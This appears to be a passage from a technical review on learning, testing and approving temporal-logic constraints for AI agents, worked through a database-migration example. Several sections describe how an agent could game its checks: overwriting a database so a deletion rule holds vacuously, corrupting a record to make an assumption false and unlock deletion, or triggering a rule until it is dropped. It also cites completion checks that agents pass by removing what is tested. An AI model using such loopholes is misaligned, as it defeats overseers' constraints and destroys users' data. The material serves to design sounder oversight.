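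Scobee and Sastry tested their method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. Later methods handle larger problems. Malik and colleagues (2021) replaced the list of candidate constraints with a neural network. This suits tasks with continuous movements, but a person can't read and approve a neural network the way they can a list of bans. Kim and colleagues (2023) addressed the tendency of such methods to forbid too much by combining demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraints. For example, if the engineer uses the contractor's server for another job where it is the fastest route, a ban on the server can no longer explain why they avoided it elsewhere.

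The assumption about the reward is harder to fix. The engineer may prefer the backup because live copies often fail, or may not know that a live copy is possible. In either case, the program would infer that live copies are prohibited, and every demonstration would be consistent with that constraint.

### Learning formulas from traces

A ban on single actions can't express an order of events, so other methods search for temporal formulas. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Daniel Neider and Ivan Gavran, 2018) starts with a set of good traces and a set of bad ones. A solver looks for a formula of size 1 that accepts every good trace and rejects every bad one. If none exists, it increases the size by one and tries again, so the first formula it finds is the smallest that fits.

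Records of successful work usually contain only good traces, and then the smallest formula that fits is "true", which permits everything. At the other extreme, a formula could permit only the exact traces in the record. Many useful rules lie in between, and the record may not distinguish them. Each rule below fits the successful trace *b, c, v, d*, but they disagree about two repairs after a failed copy:

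| Rule | *b, c, v, c, d* | *b, c, v, c, v, d* |
|---|---|---|
| Every verification has a copy before it | Permitted | Permitted |
| No copying after a verification | Rejected | Rejected |
| No deletion unless the agent has verified since the last copy | Rejected | Permitted |

The administrator wants the last rule, but all three rules permit *b, c, v, d*, so a thousand more records of that trace wouldn't single it out. One rejected repair and one approved repair would be enough to choose among the three.

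E. Mark Gold proved a general version of this problem in 1967. If the possible rules include every finite set of traces and at least one infinite set, no learner can be guaranteed to eventually settle on the right rule from positive examples alone. LTLf formulas can describe all of those sets, so the result applies to them. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2023), Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the formula's size and then choosing one that permits as little as possible. This gives a definite answer, but the size limit, which doesn't reflect what the administrator wants, helps determine how general the rule is.

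### Learning from approved plans

Approved plans seem like better evidence than demonstrations because a person has already judged them. Suppose a company runs many migrations, and each plan uses the same four actions once each. A program learns from the approved plans by treating the order of two actions as a rule if it is the same in every plan.

| Newly approved plan | Orderings that all approved plans share | Plans permitted |
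|---|---|---|
| *b, c, v, d* | All six pairs in this order | 1 |
| *c, b, v, d* | *b* and *c* before *v*; *d* last | 2 |
| *c, v, b, d* | *c* before *v*; *d* last | 3 |
| *b, v, c, d* | *d* last | 6 |

After the first three approvals, the program permits exactly the plans the administrator has approved. It has learned that the backup can happen at any time before the deletion and that the copy must come before the verification.

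The administrator carelessly approves the fourth plan because it contains the right four actions and ends with the deletion, even though the agent verifies before it copies. The only rule left is that the deletion comes last, so the program now also permits *v, b, c, d* and *v, c, b, d*, which nobody has approved. This mistake removes the protection from every later migration, whereas in an ordinary plan approval it would affect only one.

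Counting can't distinguish the careless approval from the deliberate exception, because each appears once. Suppose the program tolerated occasional mistakes by keeping any ordering that holds in at least three of the four plans. This would restore the rule that *c* comes before *v*. But *b* also comes before *v* in three of the four, so the program would now reject *c, v, b, d*, which the administrator approved on purpose.

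More approvals can only remove orderings from the learned set. To restore one, the program needs a rejection or a direct statement from the administrator. A rejection is most informative when the rejected plan is close to an approved one. For example, the plans *b, c, v, d* and *b, v, c, d* differ only in the order of *c* and *v*, so approving the first and rejecting the second shows that *c* must come before *v*.

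### Rules from the agent's own mistakes

An agent can also learn constraints from its own runs. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, use one language model to choose actions and another, the critic, to read completed runs and propose rules. Each rule has the form

G(situation → X restriction on the action)

A critic proposes rules based on error messages from the environment and on actions that wasted time. For example, an agent playing Minecraft must not make a wooden pickaxe if it already has one. The critic may propose a rule only about a situation that occurred in the run, so each rule can be traced to a particular event.

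On 100 simulated household tasks, the share completed rose from 47% to 72%. In Minecraft, where the agent had to mine a diamond starting with nothing, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5% and the average number of high-level actions fell from 45.5 to 35.8, though each setting had only five runs. In the household tests, the critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. A baseline with the same number of retries but no rules would separate the effect of the rules from that of the extra attempts.

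Most of these rules help the agent work efficiently, and Gokhale and colleagues distinguish them from safety constraints, which experts write. The difference matters because LogicGuard drops a rule that blocks the agent too often. This is sensible for a rule about pickaxes, which may be wrong if it keeps blocking the agent. But if LogicGuard treated a rule like "verify before deleting" the same way, the agent could remove that protection by repeatedly trying to delete the database.

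### Why learned constraints need their own approval

An administrator who approves a migration plan approves only that plan, in the circumstances they know about. A program that learns constraints from approved plans may generalize further, for example by allowing the plan's steps to be reordered in every future migration. How far it generalizes depends on settings the administrator never considered, such as a threshold or a limit on formula size. If the agent also chooses which plans to submit for approval, it influences what the program learns, even without trying to.

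Learned constraints should therefore be drafts, like the contracts that language models write in Zhu and Wang's system.

To avoid bringing back the interruptions that approved constraints were supposed to prevent, a program can ask the administrator only about changes that would permit something new. Adding a learned rule to an approved set can only narrow what the agent may do, so the program could adopt it automatically, as Shi and colleagues' Progent does with narrower permissions. An unnecessary rule could still block the migration, however. Dropping or loosening an approved rule gives the agent new freedom, so it should always require a decision by the administrator.

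The migration example shows how few questions this might take. When the administrator approved *c, b, v, d* and later *c, v, b, d*, the permitted set grew only by the plan they had just read, so no question was needed. The fourth approval would have added two plans that the administrator had never seen. The program could show the administrator *v, b, c, d* and ask whether the agent may verify before copying anything. Answering would take a few seconds and would probably also make the administrator look again at the plan they had just approved.

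## Constraint sets that permit too much or cannot be met

A set of constraints can be translated accurately and still not be useful. A repair can avoid the situation a rule covers, the rules together can permit plans that the administrator would reject, and sensible rules can be impossible to follow. Programs can search for these defects before the administrator approves anything, but some tests have to run again after a repair.

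### Rules that hold vacuously

Suppose the administrator also gives the migration agent an overwrite tool (*o*), so it can empty the new database before retrying a failed copy. The agent makes the backup (*b*) and copies the records (*c*), but then the verification tool (*v*) breaks. The rule G(*d* → O *v*) requires verification before every deletion (*d*), so the agent can't delete the old database. It instead proposes overwriting the old database with an empty one.

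The complete sequence is *b, c, o*. It destroys the original records without verification, yet it satisfies the rule because it contains no *d*.

A rule holds vacuously when it holds only because the situation it covers never arises. For example, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) note in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* that a system that never generates a request satisfies the rule that every request must lead to an acknowledgment. They also quote Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Beer's team also reported that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

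### The replacement test

Beer and colleagues also developed a test for vacuity, in which a program replaces one part of the formula with the value that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. If the formula still holds, that part made no difference.

In the deletion rule, the part to test is O *v*. Replacing it with "false" gives G(*d* → false), which means the agent never deletes.

| Formula | *b, c, v, d* | *b, c, o* |
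|---|---|---|
| G(*d* → O *v*) | Holds | Holds |
| G(*d* → false) | Fails | Holds |

The requirement to verify therefore matters in the approved plan but not in the repair. The right replacement for O *v* is "false" because O *v* helps the formula hold. For a part that makes the formula harder to satisfy, such as *d*, the right replacement is "true".

Beer and colleagues' method covered a limited family of formulas. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it to a much larger logic and to every part of a formula. Both methods can also produce an "interesting witness", a trace that satisfies the formula non-vacuously. For the deletion rule, *b, c, v, d* is such a trace. A checker could attach an interesting witness to each repair it passes, and the lack of one would be a warning.

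The simple replacement test is reliable only when the part being replaced occurs once in the rule. For example, a rule that the next action must either be a copy or not be a copy excludes nothing, as long as there is a next action. But if a plan has one branch that copies next and another that verifies next, replacing either half of the rule makes it fail on one branch, so both halves wrongly appear to matter. Gurfinkel and Chechik compare several definitions designed to handle repeated parts. Approvals built from simple patterns mostly avoid the problem.

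Some rules are vacuous no matter what the plan is. For example, if one rule forbids exporting records, a second rule requiring a notice after every export adds nothing, and the administrator shouldn't count it as a protection. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* covers this kind of defect, which a program can check for before any plan exists.

### Testing again after a repair

Whether a rule is vacuous depends on the plan as well as the rule, so a test at approval doesn't cover later repairs. The checker should repeat the test for each repair and compare the results. A rule that mattered in the approved plan but not in the repair deserves attention.

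Not every such change is a problem. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard all the vacuities found in real projects as faults. This is less alarming than IBM's early experience. In the migration, a careful repair may include a branch that stops and asks the administrator when the databases don't match. That branch deletes nothing, so the deletion rule holds vacuously there, as it should.

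For plans with several possible outcomes, a score is more informative than a yes or no. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, defines one for agents that learn by trial and error:

V(ψ) = 1 − P(the trace violates the hardened formula | the trace satisfies the original formula)

Here ψ is the part under test, and the hardened formula is the one with ψ replaced. V is therefore the share of successful traces in which ψ made no difference. If the databases match 90% of the time, the careful repair scores 0.1 and *b, c, o* scores 1.

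Bacchiani's main example is an agent crossing a frozen lake. If it steps on a square labelled "act", it must later visit one labelled "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without falling into a hole. The first visits "act" and then "reset", while the second avoids "act". An ordinary evaluation gives them the same result, but for the reset requirement the first path has a vacuity score of 0 and the second has a score of 1.

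Bacchiani also calculates a floor, the lowest score any agent could achieve while succeeding at a required rate. With the verification tool broken, the migration agent can't finish in any way that makes the deletion rule matter, so the floor is 1. If the tool were working, the floor would be 0, and the administrator could reasonably ask why the agent had avoided the tool.

### Checks that pass when nothing is there

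Vacuous checks also occur in software that people already use with agents. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined programs that decide whether an agent has finished a task. They found 47 checks that an agent could satisfy by removing the thing under test, all in code that had passed review. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations that resembled those in its reference list, so it never examined an invented case from a series of law reports missing from that list.

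The researchers examined their own code, and they give the number of tasks as 69 in the abstract and 57 in the introduction, so the figure is a poor guide to how common the fault is elsewhere. It does show that reviewers can miss the fault repeatedly.

One remedy is to require the protected step to happen, for example with F *v*, "eventually verify". This rejects *b, c, o* but accepts *b, c, o, v*, in which the agent verifies after destroying the original. A rule about effects is safer. If *w* stands for any action that removes records from the old database, the rule G(*w* → (¬*c* S *v*)) requires that before the agent deletes or overwrites records, it has verified and has not copied since. The action model then has to list every tool that can remove records.

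### Measuring a permitted set

A constraint set is too permissive if it allows plans that the approver would have rejected. One way to investigate is to count the plans it allows. For example, the loose deletion rule discussed earlier allowed 26 of 65 short sequences.

*Combinatorial diversity metrics for the analysis of policy processes* (2020) uses a similar count that includes each activity only the first time it occurs. Ten unconstrained activities then have about 9.9 million traces. If activities can repeat and traces are limited to ten entries, there are about 11.1 billion. But repetition matters in many repairs, and this count ignores it. The sequences *b, c, v, c, d* and *b, c, v, c, v, d* both become *b, c, v, d*, although only the longer one verifies the last copy.

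A program can count the sequences a rule allows, even when actions repeat, without listing them. It records how many sequences lead to each state of the rule's automaton and updates those numbers one action at a time. The table gives the results for sequences of exactly six actions chosen from *b*, *c*, *v* and *d*. The strict rule also forbids copying between the last verification and a deletion.

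| Rule | Permitted sequences | Permitted sequences with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4,096 | 3,367 |
| Loose rule | 1,429 | 700 |
| Strict rule | 1,207 | 478 |

The strict rule prevents the agent from deleting the original after making an unverified second copy, but it reduces the number of permitted sequences by only 16%, so the size of a permitted set is a poor measure of danger. The cut-off is also arbitrary. *Stakeholder utility measures for declarative processes and their use in process comparisons* (2022) warns that one activity long after the cut-off can matter more than a million occurrences of other activities before it.

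Drawing random plans from the permitted set gives the approver concrete examples to judge. However, if one permitted plan in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no harmful plans. Agents also usually make repairs by starting from the approved plan and changing it where something has failed, rather than by choosing at random, so it makes sense to generate test plans the same way.

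### Mutating the approved plan

Mutation testing comes from software engineering, where programmers insert small faults into a program to find out whether its tests catch them. For an approval, a program makes small changes to the approved plan and runs each variant through the checker. The administrator would reject every variant in this table:

| Change | Variant | Loose rule | Strict rule | Strict rule and goal |
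|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the backup | *c, v, d* | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Omit the copy | *b, v, d* | Permitted | Permitted | Rejected |
| Omit the verification | *b, c, d* | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Verify before copying | *b, v, c, d* | Permitted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delete before verifying | *b, c, d, v* | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Copy again after verifying | *b, c, v, c, d* | Permitted | Rejected | Rejected |

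The loose rule lets three harmful variants through and the strict rule lets one through. Adding the goal condition catches the last one.

But a clean result depends on which changes someone thought to try. For example, omitting the verification and replacing the deletion with an overwrite gives the plan *b, c, o*, which passes even with the goal condition if an emptied database counts as gone under that condition.

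Bhardwaj and colleagues found this problem in their own checks. After they repaired the faulty ones, none of 209 deliberately damaged results passed, which suggested that at most 1.8% of bad results would get through. When they tested the same checks against new kinds of damage, 23.3% of the damaged results passed. The earlier result mostly reflected how thoroughly they had fixed the faults exposed by the original kinds of damage.

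They also tried to keep the mutations independent of the checks. The code that damages a result has no access to the check, and the result is labeled "bad" because it was damaged, whether or not a check catches it. For requirements that simple edits can't test, such as whether two files agree, five language models wrote further mutations, given only the task's purpose. An administrator could similarly ask a colleague who understands the migration, but hasn't read the constraints, to suggest ways it could go wrong.

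Anand and colleagues build a comparable test into MENTOR, their shield for written procedures. One language model translates the procedure into rules, while another writes example traces and labels each as compliant or not. A program applies the rules to the traces and compares the results with the labels. Any disagreement goes back to the translator, which can revise the rules or dispute the label, and a third model resolves any remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the rules are complete, and models can misread the same sentence in the same way.

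They also found that the evaluator of another benchmark, SOP-Bench, accepts some incorrect traces because it doesn't check the relevant tool-call arguments. Mutations should therefore change arguments as well as step order, for example so that the plan backs up the invoice database instead of the customer database.

A good test set needs acceptable variants too, such as *b, c, v, c, v, d*, to expose rules that are too strict.

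### Showing the worst permitted plan

An administrator may not want to study dozens of plan variants but could easily read one. A program can search the permitted set for the plan that does the most damage by some measure, such as the number of customer records that no longer exist anywhere.

For the migration with the strict rule, the goal condition and the overwrite tool, the search would find a plan much worse than *b, c, o*. The agent could run *o* on the old database and do nothing else, which would erase every customer record and still pass the check. The deletion rule holds because the plan contains no deletion action. The goal condition requires every record in the backup to exist in the new database, and without a backup there are no records to compare. The old database counts as gone because it is empty.

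The program could then show the administrator a question: "These constraints allow the agent to erase all customer records without making a backup. Is that acceptable?" If the administrator says no, someone adds a constraint and the search runs again. This repeats until the administrator can accept the worst plan the search finds. The migration contract would exclude this plan because it forbids any state in which the old database is gone and the new one lacks records, whichever tool the agent uses.

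The search can find only the kinds of harm that the measure counts. A migration that slows down the company's website loses no records, so the search would never return it as the worst plan. Running the search with several measures, such as records lost, data disclosed and hours of downtime, would cover more kinds of harm.

### Constraints that the agent can't guarantee

An approval can become so strict that no plan qualifies. Suppose one constraint requires the agent to delete the old database by Sunday at 22:00 and another requires it to keep that database until Monday. No trace satisfies both. A program can detect this contradiction by combining the constraints' automata and finding no path to an accepting state.

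Now suppose that the agent must delete the old database by Sunday at 22:00 but must never delete it before verification passes. There is no contradiction, since verification could pass at 20:00 and the agent could delete the database at 20:05. But verification may keep failing, and then the agent has to break one of the constraints. They are satisfiable but unrealizable:

satisfiable: some trace satisfies every constraint

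realizable: some strategy for the agent satisfies every constraint, however the environment behaves

A person reading the constraints can easily miss the difference, because people naturally imagine the migration going well. For constraints that only forbid things or set deadlines, a program can test realizability with the safety game used to build shields. The set is realizable if the starting state lies in the winning region.

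Constraints can also start to conflict partway through a task. If verification takes an hour and hasn't begun by 21:30, the agent can no longer obey both rules. A monitor for the combined constraints, like the one in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), would report the conflict immediately.

### Counterstrategies

A counterstrategy is more useful to an administrator than the error message "unrealizable", because it describes how the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. In this example, the verification tool reports a mismatch every time the agent runs it, so the agent must either delete without a successful verification or miss the deadline.

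Solving the safety game produces this explanation with little extra work. Whenever the program removes a state from the winning region, it can save the environment's move that forced the removal. The saved moves form the counterstrategy. If the counterstrategy has many branches, the administrator can take the agent's role and try different actions while the program responds with the environment's moves.

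The administrator then has to judge whether this could happen. A corrupted copy could easily cause repeated mismatches, so the constraints need to change. One solution is to make the deadline conditional. If verification has passed by 21:00, the agent must delete the old database by 22:00. Otherwise, it must keep the database and alert the administrator.

### Finding the constraints that conflict

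An approval may contain dozens of constraints, of which only two or three conflict. A minimal conflicting subset is a set of constraints that the agent can't guarantee together, but if any one were dropped, it could guarantee the rest.

Suppose the migration has five constraints: the deadline, the verification rule, the $50 budget, the ban on exports, and the rule that customers must receive a notice within two actions of the deletion. As before, the notification service can go down at any time. A program can find a minimal conflict as follows:

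1. Leave out the notice rule. The other four are still unrealizable, so discard it.
2. Leave out the budget, and then the ban on exports. The rest remain unrealizable each time, so discard both.
3. Leave out the deadline. The agent can now obey the verification rule by never deleting anything, so put the deadline back.
4. Leave out the verification rule. The agent can now meet the deadline by deleting at once, so put the rule back.

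After five tests, one for each constraint, the deadline and the verification rule remain. The method works because removing a constraint never makes the others harder to satisfy.

A constraint set can contain more than one minimal conflict, and the order of the tests determines which one the program finds. If the program had left out the verification rule first, it would have found that the deadline also conflicts with the notice rule, because the notification service could stay down all evening. Relaxing the deadline would resolve both conflicts, but relaxing only the verification rule would leave the conflict with the notice rule.

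### Assumptions the agent can break

Suppose the administrator considers repeated mismatches unrealistic and adds an assumption about the environment: if the agent starts copying by 16:00, verification will pass by 21:00. A standard way to combine it with the constraints is

assumption → (deadline ∧ verification rule)

The agent can satisfy this formula by making the assumption false. It starts copying at 16:00 and then alters one record in the new database, so the comparison fails. The formula is then true whatever happens next, so the agent is allowed to delete the old database without a successful verification. Even a non-malicious planner could find this loophole while searching for the easiest way to satisfy the formula.

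It is safer to make only the deadline depend on the assumption:

(assumption → deadline) ∧ verification rule

The verification rule now applies in every case. The agent could still escape the deadline by spoiling the comparison, so a program should also test whether the agent can make the assumption false. The program can do this by solving another game in which that is the agent's goal. If the agent can win, the administrator should reword the assumption or forbid the interference.

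### No plan, or not enough searching

When a repair fails the check, the agent can propose another, and it may keep proposing repairs even when the constraints permit none. To prove that no permitted repair exists, a planner has to search every possibility in its model. If it stops early without finding a plan, one may still exist.

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes these outcomes. Its system, CGAP, turns the descriptions of an agent's tools into a planning model, in which the inputs a tool needs are preconditions and the outputs it supplies are effects. A language model turns the user's request into goals, and a conventional planner looks for the shortest plan. The planner returns NOPLAN if it has searched every reachable state without finding a plan, and LIMIT if it stops after 2,048 states.

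The planner can't know what a tool will return, so its planning model represents only whether a value is available. Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice on Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The plan would then contain only one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. During execution, a language model adds lookups for the other city and the other date, and CGAP accepts each addition only if the remaining plan stays valid.

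This simplification makes the model optimistic, because it accepts any city's coordinates wherever coordinates are needed. Shrestha and colleagues prove that every successful execution CGAP allows corresponds to a valid plan in the model. So if the planner returns NOPLAN, no sequence of calls that passes CGAP's checks can complete the request.

The proof covers only the tools as described in the model. CGAP finds many connections by matching the names of inputs and outputs, and it can miss some. If the model omits a backup tool's ability to restore records directly into the new database, the planner may report that the migration is impossible when the copy tool breaks. An administrator who knows the backup tool could find that option in seconds.

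CGAP would need two additions to support a migration approval. It doesn't handle the administrator's ordering rules, so the planner would also have to track the rules' automata, as Wittlinger and colleagues' planner does. CGAP also assumes that each action has only one outcome, success. NOPLAN therefore means that no trace reaches the goal even if every tool works, but finding a plan doesn't show that the agent can guarantee success. Showing that guarantee still requires solving the game.

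Shrestha and colleagues compared CGAP with an ordinary agent that chooses one tool call at a time. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, except for ToolSandbox, which gives partial credit.

| Model | Method | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Ordinary agent | 52.3 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 47.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | CGAP | 81.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 |
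| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary agent | 58.6 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | CGAP | 83.1 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | Ordinary agent | 72.4 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | CGAP | 86.3 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

CGAP scored 5.1 to 28.9 points higher in all 15 comparisons, which included a measure of the accuracy of individual calls. Part of the gain came from the planner. When a language model replaced only the planner, scores fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points with the two open models. With GPT-5 mini, the change ranged from a 4.8-point fall to a 0.1-point rise, so stronger models may benefit less from formal planning. With gpt-oss-20b, a simpler planner that only followed the dependencies between tools kept most of the gain. The full search clearly helped only on tasks where one action could undo something that a later action needed.

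These results are good evidence that a planner helps weaker models finish tasks, but they don't test the proof of impossibility. Shrestha and colleagues didn't measure how often the search ended in NOPLAN or in LIMIT. Because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of facts, the search may often hit the limit on larger tasks.

### Returning the decision to the administrator

NOPLAN is a strong reason to wake the administrator, because more proposals from the agent can't help unless the model is missing an option. After LIMIT, the planner can search longer if there is time. If it still finds nothing, the message to the administrator should make clear that a permitted repair may still exist.

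The administrator also needs to know which constraints conflict and what has happened. For the migration, the message could be: "Verification has failed twice and can't pass before 22:00. The old database is still intact. The deadline and the verification rule can't both hold." The program should run each proposed change to the constraints through the same mutation tests as the original approval. Changing "verify before deleting" to "verify if possible" would resolve the conflict but also permit *b, c, d* in every later repair.

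If nobody answers by 22:00, the agent will break a constraint whatever it does. The administrator can prepare for this by ranking the constraints. Without a ranking, the agent should keep the old database, because it can still delete it later but can't undo an unverified deletion.

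## How well people understand the constraints they approve

Tests can show which plans a set of constraints permits, but a person still has to decide whether those are the right plans. The administrator had only four steps to judge when they approved the plan *b, c, v, d* (back up, copy, verify, delete), but to approve the strict deletion rule they must judge a formula that permits more than a thousand sequences of six actions. Approving constraints instead of a fixed plan is an improvement only if the administrator can work out what the formula allows.

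### Judging what a formula permits

Researchers often call temporal logic easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but their own authors. So they ran an experiment with 62 adults, some of them volunteers from the general public and others from research groups in formal methods, the field that specifies and checks systems mathematically.

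Each participant saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag, each paired with a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time intervals to temporal logic. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the stationary red agents. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

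An administrator approving constraints faces much the same question. Suppose a specification requires blue to take the flag and return home but doesn't mention the red agents. A reader who pictures a sensible route will call the specification valid, although it also permits a route straight into a red agent. The loose deletion rule has the same flaw, since it looks fine to anyone who pictures the sequence *b, c, v, d*.

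On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants also tended to make the more dangerous error, which was to accept a specification that permitted a loss. They were wrong about these specifications more often than right, although they judged valid ones correctly more often than not. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, without considering the other plans the specification allowed.

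Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with score (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field best were very confident in both their right and wrong answers, so an expert's confidence that a formula is safe is weak evidence of its safety.

The experiment compared the raw formula, an indented English version and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only difficulty. Longer specifications weren't significantly harder either, though even the longest had only 49 symbols.

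An administrator might do better than these participants, who had just learned the game and had little to lose from a mistake. But familiarity with the subject can also mislead people. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Vinter and colleagues with computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a specification referred to real things, the computer scientists tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from the logic. An administrator who reads *v* as "verified" could similarly assume the databases matched.

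### Common misreadings

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) studied where misunderstandings of linear temporal logic (LTL) come from. They began the project after two of them attended a robot planning talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

The study tested three skills: putting a formula into English, writing a formula for an English sentence, and judging whether a particular trace satisfies a formula. It had four rounds. Three were written surveys, one each of 90 students, 57 students, and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. In the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped separate misconceptions from careless mistakes.

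Participants made the most errors when writing formulas. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, they tended to do well at translating formulas into English. Their common errors included misunderstanding "eventually" and "until", and overlooking or adding an "eventually" or an "always".

Readers can easily add an operator that a formula doesn't contain. In one question, Greenman and colleagues asked whether the formula "Red" holds for a panel of lights on which red is off at first and on from the second step. It does not, because a formula without a temporal operator describes only the first step. A reader who mentally inserts "eventually" will answer yes.

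A missing or extra "always" (G) would matter a great deal in the migration:

| Formula | *b, c, v, d* | *b, c, d* |
|---|---|---|
| G(*d* → O *v*) | Permitted | Rejected |
| *d* → O *v* | Permitted | Permitted |
| G(¬*d* U *v*) | Rejected | Rejected |

The first formula is the intended rule, that every deletion has a verification before it. The second lacks the G, so it constrains only the first action and lets the agent delete at any later point without verifying. A reader who mentally supplies the missing "always" would approve the second formula.

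The third formula has an extra G. Without it, ¬*d* U *v* means that the agent doesn't delete until it has verified. The G requires this condition to hold at every step, including the step at which the agent deletes. The condition fails at that step because the agent is deleting and not verifying. The formula therefore forbids every deletion, even in the plan the administrator approved.

This error appears in *VeriPlan* (2025), which presents a planning assistant for people without technical training. One of its example rules is that a cook can't brown meatballs before mixing the ingredients. The formula printed beside the rule, with shortened names, is G(¬brown U mix), which forbids browning altogether if mixing and browning are separate steps.

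Greenman and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging for an administrator who only reads formulas that a program has drafted, since reading formulas was easier than writing them. But a correct paraphrase isn't enough, because someone could read the loose rule accurately and still not think of the repair with an unverified second copy.

### Plain English and confirmation

In VeriPlan, the user describes a task, and a language model sorts the requirements into categories such as "sequential order" and translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL). To help the user check each rule, the system translates it back into plain English, and the user approves it or asks for another version. The user can also set how strict each rule should be. A checker then compares the language model's plan with the rules and lists any the plan breaks. The language model has up to three attempts at a valid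 plan.

Twelve people tried the system on tasks such as planning a dinner party and escorting feuding relatives through a hospital. Each used the full system and three versions with parts removed. They rated the full system significantly higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than the version without the step for confirming rules. Five lost patience with that version and gave up after at most two attempts, because it had misread their rules and they couldn't correct it. All twelve said being able to check and adjust the rules gave them a sense of control.

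These are ratings of how well the system seemed to work. The study didn't test whether people would catch rules that were deliberately wrong, and people can feel in control while missing a serious error. As with any back-translation, an error in the formula can also fail to show up in the English.

Ten of the twelve participants wanted the checker's messages to suggest fixes, not just list the broken rules. One proposed that the system suggest which constraints to change but warn against changing those that protect someone's safety. Four found the strictness settings unclear because they couldn't tell what a given percentage would do. An approver who sets a risk threshold could have the same difficulty.

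### Structure and examples

Breaking a long formula into parts may also help people understand it. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) develops a version of LTLf in which a short formula at the top refers to whole subtasks, each with its own formula below. For the migration, the top level could require the agent to finish "secure the records" before starting "remove the old database". A lower level would define securing the records as making a backup, copying and then verifying.

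In the user study, people understood complex tasks more easily in this form than as a single formula. However, a clearly structured task description can still omit a requirement.

Example traces avoid much of the difficulty because the person doesn't have to interpret the formula. A program checks whether the formula allows a trace, and the person decides whether the trace should be allowed. In the table of misreadings, the approved plan exposes the formula with an extra G, and the trace *b, c, d* exposes the one with no G.

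As in mutation testing, the examples should include plans the administrator would refuse as well as plans they want. Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues tended to overlook losing plans, and an aid that shows only good examples could reinforce that habit.

There is some indirect evidence that people judge single traces more accurately than specifications. Siu and colleagues found this difference when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data on traces and compared it with their own results on specifications. The comparison isn't fair, because Greenman and colleagues' participants all had training in LTL and chose between two answers instead of three. Those participants also had more trouble with traces that broke the formula than with traces that satisfied it. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example executions beside a specification, but they didn't test this. They also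 suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, which would make it harder to approve one by default.

A counterexample is a permitted trace that breaks some further requirement. People who are shown one don't have to imagine the bad plan themselves. But someone still has to state the requirement, just as showing the worst permitted plan requires choosing a measure of harm.

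### How carefully people review plans and actions

Instead of approving constraints, people can review what the agent proposes, but they often do that badly too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

People approve small requests more often than whole plans, which suggests that they engage more with a whole plan than with a long series of small requests. The high approval rate for requests doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another design.

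Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing these prompts with automatic review. The decline over a session is still a good reason not to send the administrator every minor repair.

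By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. These users may have fully understood their rules and just wanted fewer interruptions. People can therefore approve constraints as carelessly as single actions, and the consequences last longer.

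Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files, changing production settings and running destructive commands. 64% of the developers often approved at least one kind without close review.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to examine requests less closely, so scrutiny may be weakest where the agent does the most on its own.

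Developers who knew about the risks didn't review more carefully either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

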